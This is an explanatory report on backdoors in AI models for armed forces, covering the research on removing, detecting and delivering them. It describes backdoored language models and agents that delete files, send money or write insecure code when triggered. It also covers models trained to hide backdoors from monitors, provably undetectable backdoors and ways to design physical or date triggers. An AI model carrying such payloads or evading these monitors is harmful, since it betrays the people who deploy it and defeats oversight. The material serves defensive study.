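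The usual measurements can miss a backdoor that survives cleaning. *BadNets* and much later work measured whether the trigger produces one particular wrong answer. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that a common form of unlearning often leaves the trigger working but attached to a different answer. The cleaned camera might label a marked tank "ambulance" instead of "civilian". A tester who counts only "civilian" labels would then record an attack success rate of zero, even though a weapon using the camera would still hold fire. The tester should therefore count any change of answer that the trigger causes.

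### Removing an unknown backdoor by planting a known one

Several teams tried a less direct approach in 2026. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors rely on some of the same parts of the network, removing the known one may also disable the unknown one.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first checked whether such shared machinery exists. They recorded how a trigger changes the signals inside a language model and compared the changes for different triggers with the same payload, complying with harmful requests. They scored similarity as 1 when two changes point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as a nonsense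 word and a style of writing, mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

They then compared their method with others on a model with 8 billion weights. The table shows the remaining attack success rate for three unknown triggers, measured with one attempt at each of 99 harmful requests.

| Cleaning method | Nonsense word | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
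| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Pruning half of the added weights | 74.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% |
| Planting and removing a known backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

The known backdoor worked far better than ordinary fine-tuning or pruning, and the model's answers stayed about as useful as before. One rival method also cut the nonsense-word rate sharply, to 8.1%, but it lowered the model's usefulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

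However, the defender has to know what the attacker wants. Iwahana and colleagues found that a known backdoor with a different payload, which made the model insult the user, did not reliably remove the one that made it comply with harmful requests. A force might reasonably guess that an enemy wants a vision model to label tanks as civilian. It would find it much harder to list all the ways someone could slant a planning assistant. The team also didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it and designed a backdoor to avoid the shared machinery.

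#### Payloads that resist

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of payloads. The team, which includes researchers from the French defence company Thales, used six language models with eight backdoors each. Depending on the trigger, a model would switch to French or German, turn positive or negative, write in capitals or small letters, or give its name as Bob or Alice. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger, then checked whether the other seven still worked.

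In a model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the letters also disabled the French one. The same amount of training on clean text had no such effect, so the model hadn't simply forgotten the French backdoor. The method also worked on a family of models that had learned French and German backdoors much earlier, during pretraining, where removing either one disabled the other.

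But the backdoors that produced the two fixed sentences about Bob and Alice hardly weakened when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. That is discouraging for anyone worried about agents, because a backdoor that makes an agent run one memorised command looks more like a fixed sentence than a change of language. All the triggers also consisted of three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form, which wouldn't help against triggers such as an orange square or a change of date.

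#### Agents that act

Results on agents were more encouraging. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used an agent with 8 billion weights, which handled files, email and bank payments. The triggers included the user's location, the language of the request and the network address, and the actions they set off included deleting a directory, sending money and emailing an outsider. The researchers installed one backdoor in the role of attacker and a second in the role of defender, then trained the agent to ignore the second.

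Adding the defender's backdoor was enough to erase the attacker's in about 56% of 115 experiments. In other cases the attacker's backdoor survived, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the defender's payload. The final step removed almost all the surviving backdoors. When the researchers trained the agent to continue the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, and ordinary performance dropped by about 4 percentage points. When they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the payload, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

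An attacker could respond by planting several backdoors. When the same agent had two to four, adding the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Training the agent to ignore the defender's trigger then cleared 19 of 21, but the attacker needs only one backdoor to survive.

Huang and colleagues also looked inside a cleaned agent. It did its job properly when an input contained the original trigger, but words connected with the trigger still showed up in its middle layers, so the agent had kept some ability to recognise it. Nobody has shown that an enemy could use this remaining ability to restore the backdoor, but a force that keeps training its agents has reason to repeat its tests after each update.

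The experiment made defence easier than it would be against a real attacker. Each backdoor made the agent write a phrase announcing that it had detected a trigger, which a real attacker would have no reason to include. Triggers of the same type shared the same phrase, and the researchers think this explains why the original backdoor never survived the second intact when both had triggers of the same type. All the tests also used one model and one set of practice tasks.

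The known material that is added and then unlearned may not have to be a backdoor. In *BackFlush* (2026), Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues added harmless data to language models and then made the models unlearn it, which left an attack success rate of about 1%. They decide whether a model needs this treatment by comparing it with a clean model, which a force that has only the supplier's file may not have.

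These methods have worked best on modest-sized language models, against backdoors the attackers had not strengthened, and when the backdoor the defender planted resembled the attacker's. In every case the researchers knew the original trigger and could check whether it still worked. A force cleaning a suspect model can confirm only that its own planted backdoor is gone. To estimate the chance that the enemy's is gone too, the force would have to backdoor some models itself, clean them the same way and count how many triggers still worked. That estimate would be too optimistic if the enemy had used a kind of trigger the force's engineers hadn't thought of.

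## Testing a finished model for hidden triggers

A force that has bought or cleaned a model still has to decide whether to use it. The evaluator doesn't know the trigger or the payload, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor. The four main kinds of test each need a different level of access.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Access needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Sends inputs and checks the outputs | Permission to use the model | Reveals a backdoor only if an input happens to trigger it |
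| Weight analysis | Looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model | The weights, and usually clean models to compare them with | The signs are fainter in large models |
| Trigger inversion | Searches backwards from the model's behaviour for an input that would activate a backdoor | The weights, and enough computing power for many runs | Slow, and weak against unusual triggers |
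| Reading activations | Records the signals inside the model while it handles an input | The weights, or a supplier who will install the monitor | Usually gives a warning only when the trigger arrives |

If a supplier keeps a chatbot's weights to itself, the force can only test the chatbot's behaviour and has to rely on the supplier for the other three methods. A force that has the weights of a drone's vision model can try all four.

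### Why nobody can try every trigger

A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Suppose an evaluator can test 1,000 phrases a second.

| Length of trigger | Possible phrases | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| 3 tokens | 125 trillion | About 4,000 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 million trillion | About 200 million years |

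Two uncommon words can easily take up four tokens. The evaluator would also have to try each phrase with several kinds of request, because a backdoor may act only on coding questions. They would then have to recognise the payload when it appeared. Image triggers are even harder to search for, because a black-and-white patch of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, and a real trigger could be any sticker, badge or paint scheme.

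Many backdoors are less exact than their makers intended, which makes them easier for an evaluator to find. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, reports that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, one token from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time, so an evaluator could have found that backdoor by trying single tokens. A much larger model, with 8 billion weights, also responded often to fragments, especially those with at least three of the five tokens. A third model was less susceptible, and an attacker could train a model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

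### IARPA's sealed tests

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, tested detectors under conditions fairly close to those a buyer would face. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained sets of clean and backdoored models. It gave research teams some to practise on and kept others sealed on its server. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged programs, and NIST ran them on the sealed models.

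The programme came to rely on two scores, cross-entropy and AUROC. Cross-entropy penalises a detector most heavily for wrong answers given with high confidence. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector.

Results depended heavily on the type of model. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis was fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had many reference models to learn from. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion needed far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method, especially on larger models. A detector that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models, and adapting one took the teams a lot of work.

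Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The programme didn't evaluate reasoning models, agents or any model with more than about 7 billion weights. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about the models behind Maven's chatbots, but they are more relevant to a small classifier on a drone.

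#### Detectors that learned the test

Many detectors overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of the practice models that didn't carry over to other models. Some were very sensitive to details such as how long NIST had trained a model. Combining several detectors raised scores on the test models but gave mixed results on models held back for a further check. Combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from one team, so a force has reason to buy its detectors from more than one source. NIST warns that a detector's score on its public leaderboard applies only to that set of models.

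*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier contest in which the organisers trained small backdoored image classifiers to resemble clean models. In the final round, three well-known detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on 1,000 classifiers of handwritten digits, while the best entrants scored between 0.997 and 1.0. The entrants had not chosen the backdoors, and the result is good evidence that a backdoor that evades today's detectors may not evade later ones.

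The contest also gave defenders 1,000 networks labelled clean or backdoored to learn from in the main detection round, whereas a force that buys one model may have no comparable examples. Even the winners were poor at working out what the trigger looked like, and when they tried to mark its place in the image, their best score for overlap with the true area was 28%.

#### Clean models that look guilty

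False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI because detectors often flagged clean models that had learned the kind of false shortcut described earlier. Such an alarm points to a real flaw, but it doesn't mean anyone tampered with the model.

Suppose a force tests 1,000 models, of which ten have backdoors. Its detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones:

- 9 of the 10 backdoored models raise an alarm
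- about 50 of the 990 clean models raise one too

Only nine of about 59 alarms, or 15%, are correct, so the force needs a second way to check a flagged model before it accuses a supplier. Only one of the roughly 941 models that pass has a backdoor, assuming the enemy's backdoor resembles the ones used to measure the 90% detection rate. But a foreign service that obtains the detector can keep changing its backdoor until the detector misses it.

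### Weaker backdoors

NIST had put a model in its test sets only if the backdoor worked reliably. An attacker may not need a reliable backdoor, as the roadside camera example showed, so the TrojAI evaluators went back to models that NIST had trained but left out because their backdoors were too weak.

In the 2024 round on large language models, NIST required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on those models. The evaluators then ran the same four detectors on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about chance.

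With only 12 models, luck alone could move a score by 0.15 or more, but that is much too little to explain a fall from 1.0 to about 0.5. A buyer who chose that detector for its perfect score would have had almost no protection against these 12 models.

The same check on an earlier round gave a very different result. The evaluators ran every detector that the teams had submitted up to March 2024, and the median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. The models in that round answered questions about a text, and NIST scored each backdoor from 0 to 1 by how closely the triggered answers matched the payload. The original test required a score of at least 0.75. Most of the weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6.

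Making a backdoor weaker doesn't reliably hide it. The backdoors in the question-answering round were much weaker than the originals, but most detectors still worked. The two rounds used different models, tasks and detectors, so it's unclear which difference mattered. An evaluator should ask for a detector's results on weak, unreliable backdoors as well as strong ones, and on models like those the force will use.

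### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Trigger inversion becomes more practical if something narrows the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for language models that exploits memorisation. Models can repeat pieces of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word, and some of the outputs closely match poisoned training examples, trigger included.
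2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary questions and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the question, make its output unusually predictable and change its answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

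The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed hostile reply when triggered and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 13.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves. The scanner caught both of the models that other people had built, but those two had the same trigger and payload as many of the team's own, so they are weak evidence about unfamiliar backdoors. The scanner's last step also used a different measure for each payload, one for repeated replies and one for flaws in code. An evaluator worried about slanted intelligence summaries would have to devise another measure.

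Microsoft describes the scanner as one layer of defence. It needs access to the model's weights and works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. It has been tried only on language models, so it does not yet help find a backdoor that makes a vision model classify marked tanks as civilian.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's main assumption on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation, with one of 512 outputs related to the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied backdoors added by fine-tuning, when a model sees a fairly small set of examples. A model poisoned by a few hundred documents among billions in pretraining might not repeat any of the poisoned ones.

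Other attempts to recover triggers from language models have had mixed results. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed that the evaluator already knew the payload. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 conference paper, describes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

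With image models, the evaluator may recover a pattern that nobody can interpret, which would leave a force unable to tell its troops what marking to look for. The TrojAI evaluators entered a method in a 2024 contest whose organisers had planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier. The organisers showed the reconstructed triggers to 100 people and asked them to choose from eight descriptions. For a clownfish patch, 92% chose correctly, and for a smiley face, 82% did. Only 5% chose correctly for an elephant-skin texture, which is worse than guessing.

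### Finding a trigger in the weights

A newer form of weight analysis is meant to identify the trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, leaving only the changes made by fine-tuning. Khilar measures how strongly those changes affect each token in the vocabulary, then compares the results with those from a few clean models tuned from the same base. The token with the most unusual score is the candidate trigger.

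For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger. For one trigger phrase containing "ledger", it ranked that word first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating these backdoors, which makes overfitting less likely, but also built every backdoor in the study.

Khilar also tried to defeat the method. Keeping fine-tuning from changing the layers the method reads wasn't enough alone, as the method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models. An attacker who knew the method's scoring formula could do much better by training the model to keep the score low. Recovery then fell to zero in two models at every strength tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a scanner that reported several candidates might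 find it, but with more false alarms.

The models had fewer than 500 million weights. Larger models may be harder to test. Khilar cites work by Lelle on backdoored adapters in which AUROC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. The subtraction also needs a trustworthy base model, because a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in both files and would largely cancel out.

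### Watching the signals inside

Some of the highest scores come from methods that read a model's activations, the signals that pass through it as it works. Most of these methods detect a trigger when it arrives. They don't certify a finished model before deployment, because there may be nothing unusual to see without a triggered input. A force would have to run the monitor alongside the model in the field and decide beforehand what a drone should do when the monitor raises an alarm.

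#### Anthropic's probes

In 2024 Anthropic tested a very simple monitor on its sleeper agents, the backdoored models described earlier. The researchers gave a model two short texts, one in which an assistant confirmed that it was a helpful AI and one in which it denied this. They recorded the signals halfway through the model for each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. For each new prompt, they then measured how far the model's signals lay along that direction.

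This separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written a word. The two texts didn't mention the trigger or the payload. Similar questions scored above 0.99, and the method also worked on Anthropic's other sleeper agents. On a model without a backdoor, it correctly found no difference between the prompts.

The researchers then tried 1,000 random directions, and the best scored 0.953. The signal was evidently so strong that even a randomly chosen direction could detect it. Anthropic warned that this strength might be a side effect of how it had inserted the backdoors. It had built every model in the test, so the result didn't show whether the probes would work on models built by others.

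In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probes and tested them on other backdoors in six models. Two versions of the probes scored between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model. Anthropic's questions may have been a poor match for these backdoors, because some of the payloads, such as labelling a film review with the wrong sentiment, have little to do with an assistant being dangerous. But an evaluator who doesn't know the payload can't choose questions to suit it.

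The TrojAI evaluators found something similar when they trained probes for the backdoors in the 2024 language-model round, with a median AUROC of 0.993. The average was 0.998 when the payload always came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. How well the probes detected a backdoor depended more on how NIST had planted it than on how reliably it worked.

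#### Do backdoors have something in common?

If different backdoors share internal mechanisms, a monitor trained on one might detect others. To look for shared mechanisms, Mahmoud and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's signals into thousands of simpler features. In one model, five features stood out in at least two of three backdoors. Turning one of them down cut the success of a different backdoor by 96%, although the team hadn't used that backdoor to choose the features.

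A classifier trained on a single backdoor had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81 on the others. This suggests that the backdoors share some internal mechanisms, but the classifier is too weak for use in the field. Even at 0.81, a harmless input would look more suspicious than a triggered one about one time in five. The features also had less effect on a backdoor written directly into the weights, where turning down the most effective feature cut the attack by only 42%. The team created all the backdoors itself.

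*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a harmless trigger that switched the output from English to French or German. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour. An engineer could therefore switch off a feature that detects the trigger well and leave the backdoor working.

#### Functional attribution

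Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test a model without reading its activations. They repeatedly make slight changes to the model's weights and record how its confidence in each answer rises and falls. Two ordinary photographs of aeroplanes should produce similar patterns, because the model uses the same mechanisms to recognise both. A photograph that the model labels "aeroplane" only because of a trigger depends on different mechanisms, so its pattern should not match.

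The new method scored at least 0.98 on language models that the team had backdoored. In one hard case, the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on it, while four methods that read activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. In another hard case, the team had trained the model to hide its backdoor from monitors that read activations, and the new method scored 1.0.

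For images, Keenan and colleagues tested their method on backdoored models from a public collection, which is a better test of whether it works on other people's backdoors. The score they used combines stopping the attack with keeping the model accurate, where 0.5 means no net benefit and 1.0 is perfect. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 over seven attacks and the best rival averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% was poisoned, their method scored 0.63 and the best rival 0.59, so neither gave much protection against an attacker careful enough to poison so little data.

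The method also needs trusted examples and much more computing than an ordinary monitor. The team suggests first running a monitor that needs less computing, then using this method to check its alarms. That could work in an analyst's office, but it would be hard to do on a small drone in the last seconds before a strike.

#### A test on other people's backdoors

Haselhorst and colleagues tested their detector on backdoors from several sources. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal signals on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The evaluator then gives both models varied prompts and examines those where the two models' signals differ most.

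The detector ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. On its main measure, a ranking that put every group related to the backdoor at the top would score 1.0. The detector scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on four backdoored models from other researchers, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. Its ranking can give a person a list of topics to investigate before deployment, even if nobody has found the exact trigger.

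The team deliberately included a few groups of test prompts on subjects close to the triggers, which made detection easier. A force wouldn't know the triggers, so its prompts would cover the right subjects only by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train backdoored models to evade the detector, and found that they couldn't suppress the warning without weakening the backdoor. They tested one natural method, and a foreign service could try others.

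#### Backdoors that look normal inside

Many detectors rely on the assumption that a backdoor adds something abnormal. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, question this assumption for backdoors planted during pretraining. They studied harmless triggers that made models of three sizes switch to French or German. They compared the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) that mattered most to the trigger with the ten that mattered most to writing normally in that language. Between three and six heads were in both groups.

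A monitor that looks for unusual mechanisms inside a model could miss a trigger that uses the model's ordinary ones. This is a particular concern when an outsider poisons web text, because that backdoor would enter during pretraining. Several of the same researchers had helped build the models. A backdoor that switches languages can also easily reuse existing mechanisms, since a bilingual model already has them for both languages. It is unknown whether a harmful payload would work the same way. Functional attribution also depends on a difference between normal and triggered mechanisms, and Keenan and colleagues tested it only on language backdoors added by fine-tuning.

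### Backdoors that tests can't find

All these methods could improve, but some backdoors may be impossible to detect with any practical test. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about this, one for an evaluator who can only use the model and one for an evaluator who can also read its weights.

The proof for an evaluator without the weights uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker builds a signature check into the model, and the payload appears only when the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. The evaluator would have to forge a signature to find even one input that sets off the payload. The proof therefore holds as long as secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on.

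A backdoor is harder to hide from an evaluator who has the weights, because that person might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can still hide one in two simple kinds of network that begin with a layer of random numbers. The attacker creates the backdoor by secretly drawing those numbers from a skewed source, then trains the rest of the network normally. Telling the skewed numbers from unaltered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

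Khilar notes that there is a different problem for each kind of network. One is continuous learning with errors, which amounts to telling pure noise from noise with a faint regular pattern in one secret direction. The other is sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a weak pattern that involves only a few of a very large number of measurements.

Nobody has proved either hardness assumption, and a fast algorithm for one of the problems would remove the guarantee for that kind of network. In November 2026 Khilar still treated the theorem as a limit on what an auditor can achieve. Khilar also describes later work that extends the idea to pretrained image networks, and a result for some deep networks that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power, so a faster algorithm would not overturn it. An assessor who relies on these results should check with a cryptographer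 that the assumptions still hold.

#### Who could use such a backdoor

The theorem is about an attacker who constructs the weights, such as a dishonest supplier. An outsider who can only poison training data is in a weaker position. As Kaneko's proof showed earlier, poisoned labels can't teach a model a rule that it couldn't learn from examples, and a signature check is meant to be such a rule. The undetectable backdoor is therefore a reason to worry more about who trained a model than about the web data they used.

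The proof covers only tests on the finished model, so it doesn't rule out checks on the model's history. A customer who chose the random numbers used in training and could repeat it would notice if the supplier had used different ones. If an intruder swaps the model file on a server, the new file will have the wrong hash, however well its backdoor is hidden.

#### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

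In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a user can sometimes get the right answer from a model with an undetectable backdoor. The idea is never to show the model the suspicious input. Suppose the correct answer to any number is three times that number, and the user wants the answer for 7 but fears that 7 is the trigger. The user picks a random number, say 45, and asks the model about 52 and 45 instead:

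answer for 52 − answer for 45 = 156 − 135 = 21

That is the correct answer for 7, even though the model never received 7 as input. The attacker can't prepare for this, because the user picks a new random number each time. A real model also makes ordinary mistakes, so the user repeats the process with many random numbers and combines the results.

The method works only if the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, which lets the user combine the answers to disguised questions into the answer they want. Some forecasting or sensor calculations might come close to following such a rule, but recognising a tank does not, because nobody knows how to combine a model's answers about two scrambled photographs into the right answer about a third. For such tasks, the force can still use the cleaning methods described earlier, though none of them comes with a similar proof.

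## Checking whether the trigger could reach the units and stay secret

Even if a backdoor survives further training and passes every test, it does nothing until the trigger reaches the model. To affect a whole force, an attacker has to get the trigger to hundreds or thousands of units at about the same time, because if a few units fail days before the rest, the force can withdraw the model everywhere. The trigger also must not appear in the units' ordinary work before then, perhaps for years.

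It is hard for a trigger to both reach the units and stay secret. A signal that easily reaches every unit is likely to be common, and a common signal will set off the payload too early. The table compares four types of trigger.

| Trigger | Units it can reach | What makes it unreliable | How the force might discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a shared feed | Every system that reads the feed | Software may drop or rewrite the text before the model reads it | A reader notices an odd phrase, or a common one sets off the payload by accident |
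| An object or marking in view | Every camera that sees it | Distance, angle and poor visibility | Soldiers notice what the ignored vehicles have in common |
| A date | Every unit whose software tells the model the date | The attacker has to choose the date long in advance | Testers set the clock forward |
| A situation that arises naturally | Every unit that meets the situation, even with no connection | The attacker may not control when it happens | The situation comes up in an exercise |

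### Text in a shared feed

A phrase planted in a shared library may never reach the models that search it. Retrieval software passes on only the passages that seem relevant to a question, so a trigger in a document about uniforms won't affect somebody who asks about fuel. The phrase may also disappear when someone translates or summarises the document.

The position of the trigger seems to matter less. Hu and colleagues put theirs, a rare string, either in a short message or log extract attached to the agent's task or at a random point in the task itself. With 32 attempts at each prompt, it worked on 10.5% of prompts when it was in the attached text and 12.5% when it was in the task.

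Reese and colleagues found a trade-off in choosing trigger words. Random words seldom occur together by accident, but a reader is more likely to notice them. A common idiom goes unnoticed, but people also use it innocently and set off the payload. Some of the programme's models also revealed their triggers in their output. When a prompt ended in "mercury", one model added "laboratory thermometer", which completed its trigger.

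An attacker can use an emotional tone as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to give the attacker's response whenever a request had a certain tone, such as hostile urgency. They poisoned about 1% of the training data (364 requests in one test). The tone set off the attacker's response in more than 98.25% of test requests, and the triggered requests shared no phrase that a filter could look for.

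In a crisis, staff across a force might all start writing urgent requests on the same day, so the attacker would not have to deliver the trigger. But staff also write urgent requests on ordinary bad days, and the payload would appear then too.

### Objects and markings

An object trigger works well for an attacker who wants a force's weapons to hold fire, because the attacker's own vehicles can carry it. Each drone detects the trigger when a marked tank comes into view, so the attacker doesn't have to get a message into the force's network.

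How well this works depends on the object. Reese and colleagues give success rates for the image classifier with 16 backdoors from the 2024 contest described earlier. Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face or a green star, and they worked 92% to 98% of the time. Eight were ordinary objects that appeared in the scene, and they worked 33% of the time on average, ranging from 17.6% for a chair to 42.8% for a doughnut.

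This is probably because a pasted picture is the same every time, whereas chairs come in many shapes. A painted marking is somewhere in between, because the attacker can make identical copies but can't control the angle from which a camera sees them. These results come from a single classifier, and triggers made from real objects have worked much better in other experiments.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues tested seven objects as triggers in face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without items such as sunglasses, a bandana, white tape and clip-on earrings. They trained three types of network on data that was one-quarter poisoned. Six of the objects worked at least 94% of the time in every network, except that the white tape worked 81% of the time in one.

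The earrings worked as a trigger only 58% to 85% of the time. The networks relied most on the middle of the face, and earrings hang at its edge. When the researchers edited the photographs to put the earrings on the face, the rate rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses off the face, the rate fell from 99% to 81%. A spy trying to get past a police camera would therefore do better with glasses than with jewellery. Someone marking a tank would probably also have to place the marking on a part of the vehicle that the model relies on.

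Wenger and colleagues also found that the attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger. They pasted images of sunglasses and bandanas into ordinary training photographs, and the real objects later set off the backdoor about as well as pasted ones did.

Face photographs are usually close and well lit. A drone's object detector, which has to locate objects as well as identify them, works under worse conditions. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports that earlier attacks on detectors worked on digital images but worked poorly in physical conditions. *Detector Collapse* (2024) measured attack success over 100 video frames and found that triggers with a fixed pattern became much less effective as the distance and angle changed.

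But *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) had already used natural objects as triggers to hide people from three popular detectors, with a success rate of about 100% in most scenes. The test covered up to 19 videos and 11,800 frames, including some shot from long distances and extreme camera angles. Because the experiments used different triggers and training methods, they don't give a single success rate for a marked vehicle.

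An attacker can also prepare for changes in distance and angle. *Detector Collapse* reports training a model on many varied pictures of a trigger, after which a real basketball could set off the backdoor. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an everyday mug as its trigger and is designed to work across different viewpoints, sizes and positions. An assessor shouldn't assume that messy battlefield conditions will stop an object trigger from working.

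One trigger can affect more than the vehicle that carries it. Reese and colleagues describe background triggers that change a model's output for every object of one type in a picture. With such a backdoor, one sign at a crossroads could hide all the tanks in view from the model.

#### Noticing the object

Everyday objects are easier to guess than random patterns. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) built a method to name the trigger in a backdoored face recognition model, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The correct trigger was among the method's first five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search. Even a defender with no special method therefore has a reasonable chance of identifying a trigger that people commonly wear.

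The attacker's own troops could also expose the trigger. Hundreds of them may have to paint or sew on the marking, and any of them could photograph it, even without knowing what it does. Once the fighting starts, the other side will see the marking on every vehicle that its drones ignored.

### A date

Several of the laboratory backdoors described earlier respond to a year or a change of date. A date reaches every unit at once, including those with no network connection, and nobody has to deliver it.

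A date trigger works only if the model's input reveals the date. With a chatbot, the software usually adds a line of text giving the date to each request. Liu and colleagues imitated this in a comparison test by putting the current year at the start of each instruction. A drone's vision model may receive only pictures, in which case a date can't trigger it.

The attacker also has to set the trigger date when planting the backdoor, perhaps years before anyone knows when a war will start. The attacker can't call off the payload later, so if the invasion slips by a month, the payload appears in peacetime and the force has a month to fix its models.

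Dates are also easy to test, because the next ten years contain only about 3,650 of them. At 1,000 inputs a second, an evaluator could try 1,000 inputs for each date in about an hour, whereas trying every three-token phrase at the same rate would take about 4,000 years. The evaluator would still have to recognise the payload, which is easy if a planning assistant produces gibberish but hard if its fuel estimate is slightly too low.

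### Situations that arise naturally

The trigger can also be part of the unit's own state. In *State Backdoor* (2026), it is the robot's starting position, which is much less conspicuous than a coloured object placed on the table. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), it is the robot's internal history. The backdoored language models that controlled the robots carried out the malicious command in all ten trials in every scenario but one, where they did so in nine. Without the trigger, they still did their normal jobs in most trials.

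A trigger of this kind can reach a unit that receives no messages, but it is hard for the attacker to time. If the triggering situation occurs only in war, the attacker may not have managed to reproduce it when training the model. If it also occurs in exercises, it will expose the backdoor early.

An attacker can sometimes create the situation that activates the trigger, for instance by jamming, which can cut the radio links of all the drones in an area within seconds. But drones in Ukraine often lose their links, so a payload that ran after every lost link would show up in daily use.

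An enemy could also exploit false shortcuts that clean models learn. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial images that treats a football pitch as a sign of a school, because military bases seldom have one. A pitch built on a base would mislead every unit that used the classifier and would raise no suspicion for years.

### One success or a thousand

Whether a success rate is high enough depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who wants to get into a network needs only one agent to run the command, and can keep trying. Hu and colleagues' headline figures suit that purpose because they count a success if any of 32 attempts works. By that measure, the file path worked on 92.7% of prompts in their largest agent.

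An attacker who wants to disable a force in one night may get only one attempt at each unit, and the rate for single attempts was 50.9%. Suppose 1,000 agents each receive a trigger once:

file path: 1,000 × 0.509 = 509 agents produce the payload

rare string: 1,000 × 0.018 = 18 agents produce the payload

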